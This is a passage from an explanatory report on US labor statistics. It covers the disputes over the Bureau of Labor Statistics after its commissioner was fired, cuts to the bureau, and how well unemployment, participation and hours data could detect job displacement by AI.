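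A year later the *New York Post* reported that Census Bureau staff had faked interviews for the household survey. The Commerce Department's inspector general investigated and in 2014 reported no evidence that anyone had manipulated the unemployment rate before the election. The investigators calculated that to produce September's drop in the rate, 78 interviewers would have had to work together and record every unemployed person in their samples as either employed or out of the labor force. The Census Bureau's routine checks would probably have caught them.

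### The July 2025 jobs report

The report of 1 August 2025 put July's job growth at 73,000. It also cut May's gain from 144,000 to 19,000 and June's from 147,000 to 14,000, a combined reduction of 258,000. Michael Horrigan, president of the Upjohn Institute, an employment research group, gives these figures in *BLS revisions to payroll data are concerning* and notes that economists took them as a sign that the labor market was weakening significantly. The revisions angered the White House, but they were therefore also the most useful part of the report for anyone watching for job losses.

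Trump wrote that the numbers were "RIGGED in order to make the Republicans, and ME, look bad." He also accused McEntarfer of faking job numbers in 2024 to help Kamala Harris win the election, and claimed that the bureau removed the false jobs just after the vote, in a revision of 818,000. A commissioner trying to help Harris would have been unlikely to publish that revision before the vote, but the bureau published it in August 2024, more than two months earlier, and Trump used it against Joe Biden at the time, as The Dispatch reported.

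McEntarfer also had little opportunity to manipulate the estimates. The commissioner has no role in producing them and sees them only shortly before release, as the American Statistical Association's *The Nation's Data at Risk* (2025) notes. Eighty-six senators had voted to confirm her, including JD Vance, who was vice-president when she was dismissed. Even the president's chief economist, Stephen Miran, did not repeat the claim of manipulation in an interview with Axios (*Top White House economist*, 2025), though he said the agency needed "fresh eyes."

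### The administration's case

In writing, the administration accused the bureau more of incompetence than of fraud. The White House's *BLS Has Lengthy History of Inaccuracies, Incompetence* (2025) accused the bureau of repeatedly publishing job numbers that were too optimistic and correcting them later. It argued that the early figures for May and June had helped the Federal Reserve justify keeping interest rates high. In September 2025 the bureau announced that it would probably have to remove 911,000 jobs from its count for March 2025. The White House's *BLS Revisions Show President Trump Was Right — Again* (2025) called this the largest downward revision on record.

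Some of this criticism is fair. Businesses and the Federal Reserve act on the first estimate, so an error of 125,000 jobs in one month can mislead them even if the bureau corrects it later. The 1985 release rules also require an agency to act when its revisions keep going in the same direction. But the May and June figures don't fit Trump's accusation. The White House called them too high, but they had made the economy under Trump look better, and the bureau itself corrected them.

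Large revisions had also happened before. *What Other BLS Commissioners Should've Been Fired But Weren't* (2025), a post on the economics blog Econbrowser, used a Goldman Sachs chart that adjusts two-month revisions for the size of the workforce. It found that six earlier commissioners would have lost their jobs by the standard Trump applied to McEntarfer, including Beach, whom Trump kept on. Most revisions have ordinary causes, such as employers sending in their answers late.

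The White House also listed three real mistakes from 2024. In February an employee emailed an inaccurate explanation of some inflation data to 50 outside users, whom the employee called "super users." In May a contractor started processing files two minutes too early, and some inflation data went online 32 minutes before the official time. In August a technical fault delayed the 818,000 revision by 32 minutes, and staff gave the figure to callers, including financial firms, before it was published.

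The Labor Department asked a group of officials and outside experts to examine these errors. The group's *Report on Procedures and Practices* (Swirsky, Arora and colleagues, 2024) blamed human error and found that none of the incidents affected the accuracy of the bureau's core data. It also criticized the bureau's leaders for paying too little attention to releases and said that a lack of money had held back the bureau's technology. McEntarfer, who took office in January 2024, could have been held responsible for some of these problems, which were good reasons to demand better management but are not evidence of falsification.

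### The search for a successor

Trump's first choice to replace McEntarfer was E.J. Antoni, a conservative economist and critic of the bureau. A week before the announcement, Antoni had said in an interview that the bureau should suspend the monthly jobs report until it fixed its problems, and publish only the more accurate quarterly data. When asked whether the monthly report would continue, White House press secretary Karoline Leavitt said, "I believe that is the plan, and that's the hope," Burns reported.

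Antoni's idea of suspending the monthly jobs report would have harmed early warning more than most kinds of fraud. The quarterly county figures are published so late that if AI had begun to displace workers in October, the official job counts would not have shown it until the following June. The suspension would not have required falsifying any data, and Antoni could defend it on grounds of accuracy. The bureau kept publishing the report, and economists from across the political spectrum criticized his selection, according to the Star Tribune. The White House withdrew the nomination after some Republicans objected.

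William Wiatrowski, the deputy commissioner and a career official, ran the bureau for the next year. Trump then nominated Brett Matsumoto, an inflation expert who had joined the bureau in 2015 and was on leave at the Council of Economic Advisers. The Senate confirmed him on 7 August 2026 by 51 to 47. The same vote covered dozens of other nominees (Mutikani 2026, *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner*), so the narrow margin is weak evidence of what senators thought of him. Erica Groshen, who led the bureau under Obama, welcomed his appointment. Matsumoto told senators that career staff would approve any change to data or methods, and that the bureau would announce it in advance with the research behind it.

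On the morning of Matsumoto's confirmation, the bureau published its July 2026 jobs report, with the largest downward revisions since those that preceded McEntarfer's firing. The bureau had also reported job losses in several months of 2025 and 2026, and more recently a jump in inflation. Somebody adjusting the figures to please the president would most likely have changed these. This can't rule out a small alteration somewhere, but Mutikani reported that there was no evidence of manipulation. McEntarfer saw no reason to think that anyone was altering the data, according to the Upjohn Institute's *Erika McEntarfer on trust, data, and the U.S. economy*.

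### Fewer staff and less data

The bureau's staff fell by 20.5%, from 2,321 in 2024 to 1,846 in July 2026, according to federal personnel office data cited by Pierson, Bowen and colleagues (2026) in *2026 Midyear Update*. They also found that 12 of the bureau's 36 leadership posts, including the commissioner's, were vacant on 1 July. The bureau advertised dozens of jobs in spring 2026, but most were entry-level, and new recruits cannot quickly replace people who have spent decades on one survey.

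Adjusted for inflation, the bureau's 2026 budget was 20.5% below its 2009 level. It had already fallen about 17.5% by 2024, under presidents of both parties. For 2026, the administration asked Congress to cut the budget by 8%, but Congress raised it by 0.6%, which was less than inflation. For 2027, the administration has requested a 5.7% cut and plans to move the bureau to the Commerce Department.

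Cuts at the bureau have so far affected price data more than jobs data. In spring 2025 the bureau stopped collecting consumer prices in Lincoln, Provo and Buffalo and ended about 350 detailed indexes of producer prices, according to Axios' *Trump cuts threaten jobs, inflation data collection* (2025). The administration had already disbanded a panel of outside experts that advised the bureau.

Some losses make displacement harder to detect. The bureau is moving its state figures for job openings, hires and layoffs from monthly to yearly publication. If AI started to displace workers in a few states with many call centers or insurers, the monthly national figures might barely move, and the state figures could arrive a year late. The bureau also suspended researchers' access to its confidential records at secure federal data centers, as the American Statistical Association's *Bureau of Labor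 Statistics* reports. That removed one way for outsiders to check its work.

The 43-day government shutdown in autumn 2025 caused the clearest gap in the data. Congress and the president failed to agree on funding, and most of the bureau's work stopped. Employers keep payroll records, so they could still report their October job counts later. The household survey depends on people remembering what they did in a given week, and the bureau decided not to collect October's answers after the fact. October was the first month without an unemployment rate since the monthly survey began. The bureau also could not publish monthly inflation rates for October and November. In May 2026 it held public meetings with economists about how to handle the gaps, although the missing survey answers cannot be recovered.

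Critics see a purpose in the cuts. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities argues in *Interference With and Weakening of Statistical Agencies Threaten Nation's Data* (November 2026) that weaker statistical agencies may hide the harm done by reductions in food aid and health coverage. The cuts may have that effect, but it is hard to show that anyone intended it at this bureau. Pierson and colleagues trace the staff losses to government-wide measures such as buyouts, dismissals of new employees and an order to return to the office.

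A change in employment rules could make later pressure easier, because statisticians who can lose their jobs at any time are in a worse position to refuse improper requests. In June 2026 Trump signed an order that made about 8,000 federal employees easier to fire. The order doesn't name the Bureau of Labor Statistics, but it covers some statisticians at the Office of Management and Budget, which enforces the release rules. Mutikani quotes Groshen, who fears that the government will extend the same status to employees of the statistical agencies.

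### Degradation and falsification

Unlike falsification, degradation still lets the bureau publish its real estimates, but they are less precise, less detailed or later. McEntarfer said that staff losses had hampered some operations but not the accuracy of the data, according to Rural Intelligence's *Trump Fired Her for Releasing Jobs Report He Didn't Like*. She said this in 2025, and some effects of losing experienced staff may take years to appear.

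Shrinking a survey's sample can delay a warning of job losses. Sampling error is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so losing a fifth of the sample makes the error about 12% larger. In the payroll survey, the smallest monthly change that the bureau treats as statistically significant would rise from about 122,000 jobs to 136,000. AI could already eliminate 100,000 jobs a month without the loss being statistically significant in any single month. With a smaller sample, economists would need more months of data to be confident that the loss was real.

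For early warning of job displacement in the United States, degraded statistics are a greater risk than falsified ones, and the most damaging form of degradation would be a suspension of the monthly report. A false number could do more harm than a noisy one, because people who trust it will not look elsewhere, as they can when they know a figure is uncertain. But falsification would need many accomplices and would be a scandal if one of them talked. Budget cuts are made openly, need no conspiracy and are hard to reverse once experienced staff have left. The loss of staff also makes falsification easier, because fewer people remain to review each number.

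Accusations of rigging can do harm even when the data are sound. A president who has called accurate job numbers rigged can make the same claim about numbers that show AI displacing workers, and some of the public will believe him.

### What the loss of trust may have cost

*The Value of Reliable Statistics* (Bloom, Groshen and colleagues, 2026) tries to estimate the economic cost of that damage. It starts from an index that tracks the share of newspaper articles mentioning uncertainty about economic policy. The index averaged 251.2 in the week before McEntarfer's firing and 378.0 in the week that began with it, a rise of 126.8 points.

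Other news could explain part of that rise. The jobs report contained large revisions, so the researchers used the index's movements around job reports since 1985 to estimate the effect of revisions that size, then subtracted it. This left a rise of 118.4 points. Adriana Kugler had also announced her resignation from the Federal Reserve's board on the day of the firing, and tariffs were in the news. To separate the firing's effect from these, the researchers searched Google News for that week's articles containing the word "uncertainty" and found 253, of which 47 also mentioned McEntarfer or the bureau. The researchers therefore attributed 18.6% of the remaining rise, or 22 points, to the firing.

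They then borrowed an estimate from earlier research, in which a 90-point rise in the monthly index reduces industrial production by 1.1%. They scaled that down to 22 points and to a single week:

(22 ÷ 90) × 1.1% × (12 ÷ 52) ≈ 0.06% of GDP, or $19.3 billion

Bloom and colleagues conclude that trust in the bureau's statistics is worth about $25 for every dollar of its $704 million budget.

The result depends heavily on a few choices. They also tried dividing the rise according to how many articles mentioned McEntarfer and how many mentioned Kugler, which attributes 70% of it to the firing. They calculated the loss for a full month of higher uncertainty too. They applied an estimate for industrial production to the whole economy, although most of the economy is services, which usually fluctuate less. The same earlier research found that employment falls by only 0.35%, and if GDP fell by that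 percentage instead, the loss would be about a third as large.

| Assumption | Loss of GDP | Loss per dollar of budget |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | $19.3 billion | $27 |
| Firing gets 70% of the rise | $73.2 billion | $104 |
| Uncertainty lasts a month | $83.6 billion | $119 |
| GDP falls only as much as employment | $6.1 billion | $9 |

Even the lowest of these estimates could be too high. An article that mentions both the bureau and uncertainty may be about weak hiring rather than the firing. The earlier research also measured how the economy usually behaves after uncertainty rises, and a week of headlines about one dismissal may not change companies' plans in the same way. Bloom and colleagues, however, think their baseline is conservative because the public never lost all faith in the bureau's data and because those data have many uses that the estimate leaves out. They also suggest that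 distrust may outlast the news coverage. Groshen, one of the four economists behind the study, used to run the bureau and has an obvious interest in the answer, though that doesn't make the arithmetic wrong.

The comparison with the budget is the weakest step. The $19.3 billion is the estimated cost of Trump firing McEntarfer, which a larger budget would not have prevented. The ratio of that figure to the $704 million that pays for a year of surveys therefore doesn't measure what the country would gain by giving the bureau another dollar.

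## Labor force participation and unemployment

The unemployment rate and the participation rate both come from the household survey, in which Census Bureau interviewers ask what each member of a household did during one week, usually the week containing the 12th of the month. Miller and Pitts (2026), in *More than Missing Data*, explain that a household takes part for four months, leaves for eight and returns for four more. About three-quarters of one month's sample therefore carries over to the next, which makes changes easier to measure.

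### Employed, unemployed or neither

The survey puts every civilian aged 16 or over who lives outside institutions such as prisons into one of three groups. People are employed if, during the week, they did any paid work, worked in their own business, or worked at least 15 hours unpaid in a family business. People on vacation or off sick from a job also count as employed. People are unemployed if they had no work, were available for it, and had actively looked for a job in the previous four weeks. Workers waiting for an employer to recall them count as unemployed even if they aren't looking. Everyone else is out of the labor force, including retirees, many students, and people who have given up looking for work. Receiving unemployment benefits does not affect which group a person is in.

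Three rates follow from these groups:

- Unemployment rate = unemployed ÷ (employed + unemployed)
- Participation rate = (employed + unemployed) ÷ adult population
- Employment-to-population ratio = employed ÷ adult population

In October 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 163.6 million employed people, 7.1 million unemployed, and 105.0 million out of the labor force. That gives an unemployment rate of 4.1%, a participation rate of 61.9%, and an employment-to-population ratio of 59.3%.

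Suppose a town has 1,000 adults and AI displaces 30 of them, none of whom finds another job.

| | Employed | Unemployed | Out of the labor force | Unemployment rate | Participation rate | Employment-to-population ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 600 | 25 | 375 | 4.0% | 62.5% | 60.0% |
| All 30 look for work | 570 | 55 | 375 | 8.8% | 62.5% | 57.0% |
| 20 of them stop looking | 570 | 35 | 395 | 5.8% | 60.5% | 57.0% |
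| All 30 stop looking | 570 | 25 | 405 | 4.2% | 59.5% | 57.0% |

The unemployment rate more than doubles and then falls almost to its starting point, although nobody has found work. The employment-to-population ratio falls once and stays down. It is the safest of the three measures for tracking displacement, because it doesn't rise when people stop looking for work. But it would fall just as much if 30 people retired.

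The survey counts some people who have stopped looking for work. In October, 6.0 million people outside the labor force said they wanted a job. Of these, 1.6 million were available and had looked within the past year, and 448,000 of that group had stopped because they believed there was no job for them. The bureau calls these 448,000 people discouraged workers. A displaced claims handler who last applied for a job 13 months ago is in neither of the two smaller counts.

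### The November 2026 jobs report

Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when forecasters had expected a gain of about 90,000. The bureau also lowered its figures for September and October by a total of 78,000. The unemployment rate still fell from 4.1% to 4.0%. *Welcome to the new zero* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that, in the household survey, the number of people in work rose by 22,000 and the labor force shrank by 178,000. The number of unemployed people must therefore have fallen by about 200,000, far more than the rise in employment can explain.

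Economists interpreted the jobs report in opposite ways. Elise Gould of the Economic Policy Institute said that people had given up looking for work or saw no opportunities, according to Marketplace's *Unemployment falls to 4% — but not because there’s more jobs* (2026). Heather Long, chief economist at Navy Federal Credit Union, called the report "shockingly weak." Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics called it "awesomely strong" because he thinks most people who want a job already have one, Rainey reported.

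Weinberg's reading depends on the supply of workers. Baby boomers are retiring, and fewer immigrants are arriving. In *Hiring Has Stalled. Why Is Unemployment Falling?*, Wolfers (2026) cites an estimate that more people left the United States than arrived in 2025. If the number of potential workers stops growing, the unemployment rate can hold steady without new jobs.

Break-even job growth is the number of new jobs the economy needs each month to keep the unemployment rate steady. It is roughly the monthly growth of the adult population times the employment-to-population ratio. The household survey's population figure grew by 128,000 in October, which at a ratio of 59.3% implies break-even growth of 76,000 jobs. If the population is not growing, break-even growth is zero, and aging lowers it further. Wolfers found estimates ranging from 77,000 a month, from the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas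 City, to slightly below zero, from the Dallas Fed. He attributes much of the spread to poor data on the size of the population and the number of migrants.

The highest and lowest estimates differ by about 80,000 jobs a month, or nearly a million a year. An economist who uses the wrong estimate could mistake AI job losses on that scale for the effect of demographic change.

Other figures don't settle the argument. Hourly earnings rose only 3% over the year, less than inflation and the slowest rate since May 2021, although employers should have been bidding up pay if workers were scarce. People out of work for at least 27 weeks made up 28% of the unemployed, which Laura Ullrich of the job site Indeed says is the highest share outside a recession since 1950. But there were slightly fewer discouraged workers in October than in January, and their number should have grown if many people were giving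 up.

AI could have contributed. Andrew Husby of BNP Paribas said that productivity growth was partly making up for slow job growth, which would be expected if firms were replacing workers with software. But Joe Brusuelas of the consulting firm RSM expects firms that can't find workers to use technology instead. In that case, firms would adopt AI while the labor force shrank, even if AI had not displaced anyone.

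### Removing the effect of aging

The simplest way to remove most of the effect of aging is to look only at people aged 25 to 54, whom economists call prime-age workers. Few of them are retired or in full-time education. The headline participation rate fell from 67.3% in early 2000 to 62.7% in July 2024, but the prime-age rate was about 84% at both dates. Someone who saw only the headline rate might have wrongly concluded that millions of working-age people had stopped looking for work.

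The prime-age rate leaves out two groups that AI may affect early. One is graduates who can't find a first job, most of whom are under 25. The other is older workers who lose their jobs. A 60-year-old claims handler who is laid off may call herself retired, and her exit from the labor force then looks like part of the aging trend.

Fixed age weights keep both groups in. The headline participation rate is an average of the rates at each age, weighted by each age group's share of the population:

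participation rate = Σ (population share of age group × participation rate of age group)

To remove the effect of aging, an economist holds each age group's share of the adult population at its base-year value and lets only the participation rates change. Suppose that people aged 16–24, 25–54 and 55 or over make up 15%, 50% and 35% of adults, and that 56%, 84% and 38% of them participate. The overall rate is 63.7%. Some years later the shares are 15%, 47% and 38%, and AI has reduced prime-age participation to 83%. The overall rate is now 61.9%, a fall of 1.8 points, but with the old shares it would be 63.2%. Lower prime-age participation therefore accounts for only half a point of the fall, and aging accounts for the rest.

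Age adjustment requires narrow age groups, since a 75-year-old is much less likely to work than a 56-year-old. It doesn't remove the effects of other population changes. Immigrants and people born in the United States of the same age may participate at different rates, so a fall in immigration can change even an age-adjusted rate.

Jasmine Tucker of the National Women's Law Center said that more than a quarter of a million women had left the labor force since January, partly because childcare places had disappeared as immigration fell. Immigrant women do a large share of childcare work. The total labor force was about the same size in November as in January, so the number of men in it must have grown by roughly as much as the number of women fell.

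### The labor force's missing million

Rainey reported that the labor force shrank by 1 million over the year to November 2026. Most or all of that decline may come from a change in population estimates.

The survey reaches only a sample, so the bureau weights the answers to match the Census Bureau's estimates of the size of each population group, called population controls. The bureau updates these controls every January without revising earlier months. The bureau's *Statistical summary table* (2026) shows that the labor force grew by 218,000 between January and October 2026. It shrank by 178,000 in November but was still about 40,000 larger than in January. The entire decline over the year to November therefore occurred between November 2025 and January 2026, when the new controls took effect.

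Those controls lowered the participation rate by 0.4 points, according to the bureau's *Why a +0.1 percentage point over-the-month difference in the unemployment rate*. In a population of about 275 million adults, that is 1.1 million people. Some of them may really have retired or left the country, but the figures don't show when.

The same correction changes the yearly fall in participation. The rate was 62.5% in November 2025, according to Haver Analytics, and 61.8% a year later. Without the new controls, the fall would have been about 0.3 points, less than the 0.36 points the bureau required for a statistically significant yearly change when it explained the method in 2026. Unemployment fell from 4.6% to 4.0% over the same year, too large a drop to be due to chance.

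Population estimates can also be wrong for a long time. The Government Accountability Office's *Federal Statistics* (2026) reports that the survey understated the population by 2.9 million people in 2024, probably because the Census Bureau had missed recent immigrants. The error lowered the count of employed people but had little effect on the unemployment rate.

### The smallest change the survey can detect

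The bureau calls a change statistically significant if it is at least 1.645 times its standard error, a measure of how much an estimate varies by chance from one sample to another. If nothing had really changed, a movement that large would appear only one time in ten. For the monthly change in the participation rate, the standard error is about 0.146 points:

1.645 × 0.146 = 0.24 percentage points

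The labor force has to change by roughly 670,000 people in a month for the bureau to count the change as statistically significant. For the unemployment rate, the threshold is 0.21 points, or about 370,000 unemployed people. The labor force fell by 178,000 in November, about a quarter of the change required. Even if the true labor force never changed, the estimate would move by at least 178,000 in about two months out of three, so November's figure alone is almost no evidence of whether people were leaving.

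Suppose AI displaced 100,000 people a month, none of them found work, and nothing else changed. The table compares the effect, in percentage points, with the smallest change the bureau could detect in October 2026.

| Months | Rise in unemployment rate if all keep looking | Smallest detectable change | Fall in participation rate if all stop looking | Smallest detectable change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
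| 1 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| 9 | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.37 |

If the displaced workers kept looking for work, the job losses would show up in the unemployment rate within six months. If they stopped looking immediately, the losses would take 10 or 11 months to show up in the participation rate, by which time a million people would have lost their jobs. A slower decline in participation could stay hidden for longer. The decline that Karger and colleagues' economists forecast for very capable AI would be 0.3 percentage points a year if spread evenly, which is less than the survey can reliably detect in 12 months.

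Only two monthly changes in the unemployment rate were statistically significant between January 2024 and March 2026, although the rate rose noticeably over that period. Looking at several months together makes such gradual changes easier to detect. The St. Louis Fed's *Understanding Statistical Significance in Monthly Unemployment Data* (2026) recommends treating a rise or fall of at least 0.3 percentage points over three months as a real change. The Sahm rule, a recession indicator, uses three-month averages.

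### Fewer people answer

The survey has become less precise because fewer households take part. Miller and Pitts put the response rate at 90% in 2013 and 82% in February 2020. It dropped to about 70% in the first months of the pandemic, partly recovered, and fell below 70% again in 2024. In November 2025, just after the government shutdown, it was 64%, the lowest in recent history, according to Brookings' *Why did people stop responding to federal economic surveys?*. The Census Bureau had not sent its usual letters to new households before the interviewers arrived.

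By February 2026 the survey response rate had returned to its earlier downward trend, about 3 points below its level in September 2025. Miller and Pitts found that this recovery was partly illusory, because households that joined before the shutdown were answering more often than expected, while those that joined afterward were answering less often. The last of the earlier households leave the sample by January 2027, and the overall rate could then drop further.

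A larger sample would make up for some of this, but the sample is no bigger than in 1981, and the population it represents has grown by 61% since then. The *Bureau of Labor Statistics Report to the Appropriations Committees* (2026) says that a net change of fewer than 50 answers can now move the unemployment rate by 0.1 points. Twenty years ago the survey could detect a monthly change of 0.18 points in that rate, but detecting a change that size now takes two months of data.

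Missing answers could also bias the results. Miller and Pitts cite research finding that people who reported being unemployed or out of the labor force were more likely to miss later interviews, which could make unemployment look too low. If displaced workers are among those who stop answering, the survey would understate job losses. The Government Accountability Office found that studies of the household survey had detected only limited bias, but none covered the years after 2021.

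### Participation usually lags

A displaced worker normally looks for a job before giving up, so participation should fall after unemployment rises. The exceptions are people who retire as soon as they lose their jobs and graduates who never start looking.

Earlier shocks suggest that much of the fall in employment after job displacement comes from people leaving the labor force. Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2013), in *The China Syndrome*, compared American local labor markets with different exposure to Chinese imports between 1990 and 2007. For each extra $1,000 of imports per worker over a decade, the share of working-age people with a job fell by about 0.77 percentage points. People leaving the labor force accounted for 0.55 points of this fall, and higher unemployment accounted for the other 0.22. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, found that one more industrial robot per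 thousand workers lowered the employment-to-population ratio by 0.2 points.

Neither study can show whether participation moved a few months before or after unemployment, because both compare periods many years apart. Both also rely on differences between places. Imports hit furniture and textile towns hard while other cities grew, and the national participation rate averaged the two together. AI may affect occupations that are spread more evenly across the country. If so, the national rate would show more of the damage, though still late. Participation is better suited to measuring how lasting an automation shock has been than to giving early warning of one.

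### Britain's survey failed without interference

The Office for National Statistics runs Britain's Labour Force Survey, the counterpart of the American household survey. In the early 2010s, about half of the sampled households responded. The office switched from home to telephone interviews in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and many people did not respond. In summer 2023, it also ended a temporary increase in the sample. By the third quarter of that year, the response rate was about 17%.

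In October 2023 the office decided the results were too unreliable to publish as usual. It replaced the unemployment rate with an estimate projected forward using payroll tax records and benefit claims. The survey figures returned in February 2024 with new population weights and a label warning they were still "in development." Meanwhile, the office postponed the mainly online survey it had planned as a replacement.

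The damage was worst for the question an AI shock would raise, which is whether people are leaving the labor force. The survey showed many more Britons out of the labor force than before the pandemic, and politicians debated why. In November 2024 the Resolution Foundation, a think tank, compared the survey with tax records and estimated that it had missed about 930,000 workers, so much of the apparent withdrawal from work may not have happened.

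The office let response rates fall for years and had no replacement ready when they collapsed. There is no sign that any minister wanted this. The American survey still gets answers from about two-thirds of its households, so it is far from a collapse. But the Census Bureau plans to let people answer online from 2027, which is a similar change. People may describe their job search differently on a web form than to an interviewer, and the unemployment rate could jump for that reason alone.

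The bureau therefore wants to run a second survey of 45,000 households alongside the main one for about 18 months. The whole plan would cost about $60 million a year. The bureau warned Congress that without the second survey, it might be unable to explain a large change in the unemployment rate, or to produce any estimates for a month or more. It cites the experiences of Britain, Germany and Canada as evidence that a parallel survey is necessary.

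### Where the household survey is open to tampering

Falsifying the survey answers would be difficult because many interviewers collect them, the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) belong to different departments, and outsiders can recompute the rates from the anonymous answers. But the administration's plan to move the BLS into the Commerce Department would put both agencies under one cabinet secretary. Outsiders also can't fully reproduce the BLS's tests of statistical significance, because these use unpublished standard errors.

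The household survey has no equivalent of the payroll survey's benchmark revision. Tax records can show roughly how many people have jobs, but no administrative record shows how many of the rest are looking for work. A false division of jobless people into unemployed and out of the labor force could therefore last longer than a false job count.

Changing definitions is an easier way to manipulate the unemployment rate than falsifying survey answers. If the bureau required people to have looked for work in the past two weeks, instead of four, to count as unemployed, it would classify some unemployed people as outside the labor force and the unemployment rate would fall. Economists could spot the change at once, as they did when China excluded students from its youth unemployment rate, but they could calculate the rate under the old definition only if the survey still asked the old question.

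Far fewer people produce the population controls than conduct the interviews, so an administration that wanted to hide a fall in participation would have fewer people to pressure. It could press the Census Bureau to change its assumptions about immigration, on which experts disagree. Even the routine 2026 update changed the participation rate by more than it is likely to change in any single month. There is no evidence that an administration has applied such pressure. The bureau publishes the effect of each update, and anyone with the anonymous survey answers can apply different population totals.

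A budget cut could also hide a fall in participation. Halving the sample would raise the smallest detectable monthly change from 0.24 points to about 0.34. The survey is already becoming less precise for ordinary reasons. In April 2025 the bureau relaxed its standard for the smallest monthly change in the unemployment rate that the survey must be able to detect, from 0.2 points to 0.3, or about half a million people.

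## Hours worked and payroll counts

In the payroll survey, employers report how many people they pay and for how many hours. Its sample covers about 622,000 worksites, according to Manning and Mance's *Recent Developments in Current Employment Statistics*. The survey can detect smaller job losses than the household survey can, but it leaves out the self-employed, so a freelance translator who loses all her clients never appears in it.

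### From employers' answers to a job count

To estimate the number of jobs, the bureau compares only the employers that answered both this month and last month. BLS describes the calculation for each industry, which amounts to:

jobs this month = jobs last month × (matched employers' jobs this month ÷ their jobs last month) + forecast for new and closed firms

Suppose an industry had 1,000,000 jobs in October, and employment at the matched employers fell from 400,000 in October to 398,000 in November. The ratio is 0.995, and multiplying the October total by it gives 995,000 jobs. If the forecast adds 2,000, the estimate for November is 997,000. Each month's estimate builds on the one before, so an error stays in the total until the bureau corrects it against tax records.

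Private employers also report the total hours they paid for, including holidays and sick leave. Dividing those hours by the number of employees gives average weekly hours. The sample's average can jump just because different employers answered, so the bureau smooths it. It starts with a weighted average of last month's estimate and last month's sample average, usually giving the estimate 90% of the weight. It then adds the change in the sample average since last month.

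The two results combine in a simple identity:

total hours = jobs × average weekly hours

Total hours show displacement whether an employer cuts jobs or shortens the workweek. The table applies the identity to the insurance company from the first section. The last column assumes the handlers are salaried and still contracted for 38 hours when their work shrinks.

| Stage | Jobs | Average hours | Total hours | Total hours recorded if salaried |
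|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 400 | 38 | 15,200 | 15,200 |
| After the hiring freeze | 360 | 38 | 13,680 | 13,680 |
| After the shorter week | 360 | 34 | 12,240 | 13,680 |
| After the office closes | 240 | 38 | 9,120 | 9,120 |

Average hours end where they began, although the company now uses 40% less labor.

In April 2020, American employers cut about 20 million jobs, yet the national average workweek got slightly longer because many of the people who lost their jobs had worked short weeks in restaurants and shops. Conversely, if AI displaced full-time office workers while restaurants kept hiring, the average would fall even if hours stayed the same for everyone who kept their job.

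### Why employers often cut hours first

An employer that loses orders usually expects some of them to come back. Laying off a trained worker may mean severance pay, higher unemployment insurance taxes, and later the cost of recruiting and training a replacement. Cancelling overtime avoids these costs, and the employer can restore it within a week. Temporary staff are also cheap to let go because they work for an agency. The Conference Board, a business research group, includes the factory workweek in its index of leading indicators for the American economy.

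Hours worked have an uneven record as a warning of recessions. The factory workweek shortened during 2000, before the 2001 recession, but barely changed in 2007, before the next one. The workweek of rank-and-file private employees fell by about three-quarters of an hour in the 2007–09 recession. Most of that drop came after the summer of 2008, by which time employers had been cutting jobs for months.

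Temporary jobs began to fall earlier, roughly a year before both recessions. But they also fell by more than half a million between early 2022 and 2025, when there was no recession.

### Why AI might not follow the pattern

Employers cut hours instead of jobs because they expect the work to return. If software has taken over the work for good, they have little reason to pay idle staff. They can leave jobs unfilled as people quit, as the insurer did at first. Average hours then stay the same, and the only sign in the payroll survey is weaker job growth, which a shrinking supply of workers can also cause.

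Studies disagree on whether AI is already slowing hiring. Meng and Chen (2026), in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, cite one study that found slower hiring of young workers across industries, another that found slower hiring of junior staff within firms, and a third that links AI to more entry-level hiring.

Hours data are even less useful for salaried jobs. Employers in the survey are told to report a salaried employee's standard workweek, not the hours the person actually worked. Eldridge, Pabilonia and Stewart (2021) calculate in *Improving Estimates of Hours Worked for U.S. Productivity Measurement* that salaried supervisors and other "nonproduction" staff hold about 14% of payroll jobs, and salaried production and nonsupervisory workers about 24%. Recorded hours for nearly four in ten jobs therefore change only if the employer changes the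 standard week. If an analyst's reports now take her 25 hours a week instead of 40, she is still recorded as working 40.

The data can show changes in salaried employees' weekly hours that never happened, because some employers report the same monthly total however many working days the month has. An employee reported at 173 hours every month appears to work 43 hours a week in a month with 20 weekdays and under 38 in a month with 23. The bureau estimates this effect and removes it from the seasonally adjusted figures, but the correction can't recover hours that employers never recorded.

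The survey is also weakest at measuring the cuts that employers tend to make first, which are to overtime and temporary staff. Its overtime figures cover only manufacturing, so they would miss a bank that stopped paying its clerks for extra hours. It counts temporary workers in their agency's industry because they are on the agency's payroll. If insurers replaced temporary claims staff with AI, the job losses would appear under temporary help, not insurance.

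### How much time AI saves

Economists have begun asking workers how much time generative AI saves them. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) uses a national online survey in which employed adults aged 18 to 64 report whether they used generative AI for their job in the past week. Those who used it estimate how many more hours they would have needed to do the same work without it, choosing from ranges between less than one hour and more than four. The paper counts everyone else as saving no time.

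The share of workers who had used generative AI rose from 28.2% in the third quarter of 2024 to 39.2% in the second quarter of 2026, according to the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*. Money Tracker Daily, a website that compiles official figures, gives the average private workweek as 34.4 hours (2,064 minutes) in its November 2026 *Jobs Report (Payrolls and Unemployment)*. The table uses this workweek to convert the survey's percentages into minutes.

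| | Late 2024 | Mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent using generative AI | 4.1%, or 85 minutes | 6.3%, or 130 minutes |
| Time saved | 1.4%, or 29 minutes | 2.2%, or 45 minutes |

The bureau publishes the workweek to the nearest tenth of an hour, or six minutes. The time saved grew by about 16 minutes over these 18 months. If employers had shortened the workweek by that amount and nothing else had changed, the published figure would have fallen by two or three tenths of an hour. It was about 34.3 hours in late 2024, so it has not fallen.

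AI may still have affected the demand for labor. Workers may have used the time they saved to get more done or to take longer breaks. Salaried workers' hours would not have changed in the data either way. Employers may also have hired fewer people, which would not change the average workweek. And workers are guessing how long a task would have taken without AI, so the true savings could be quite different.

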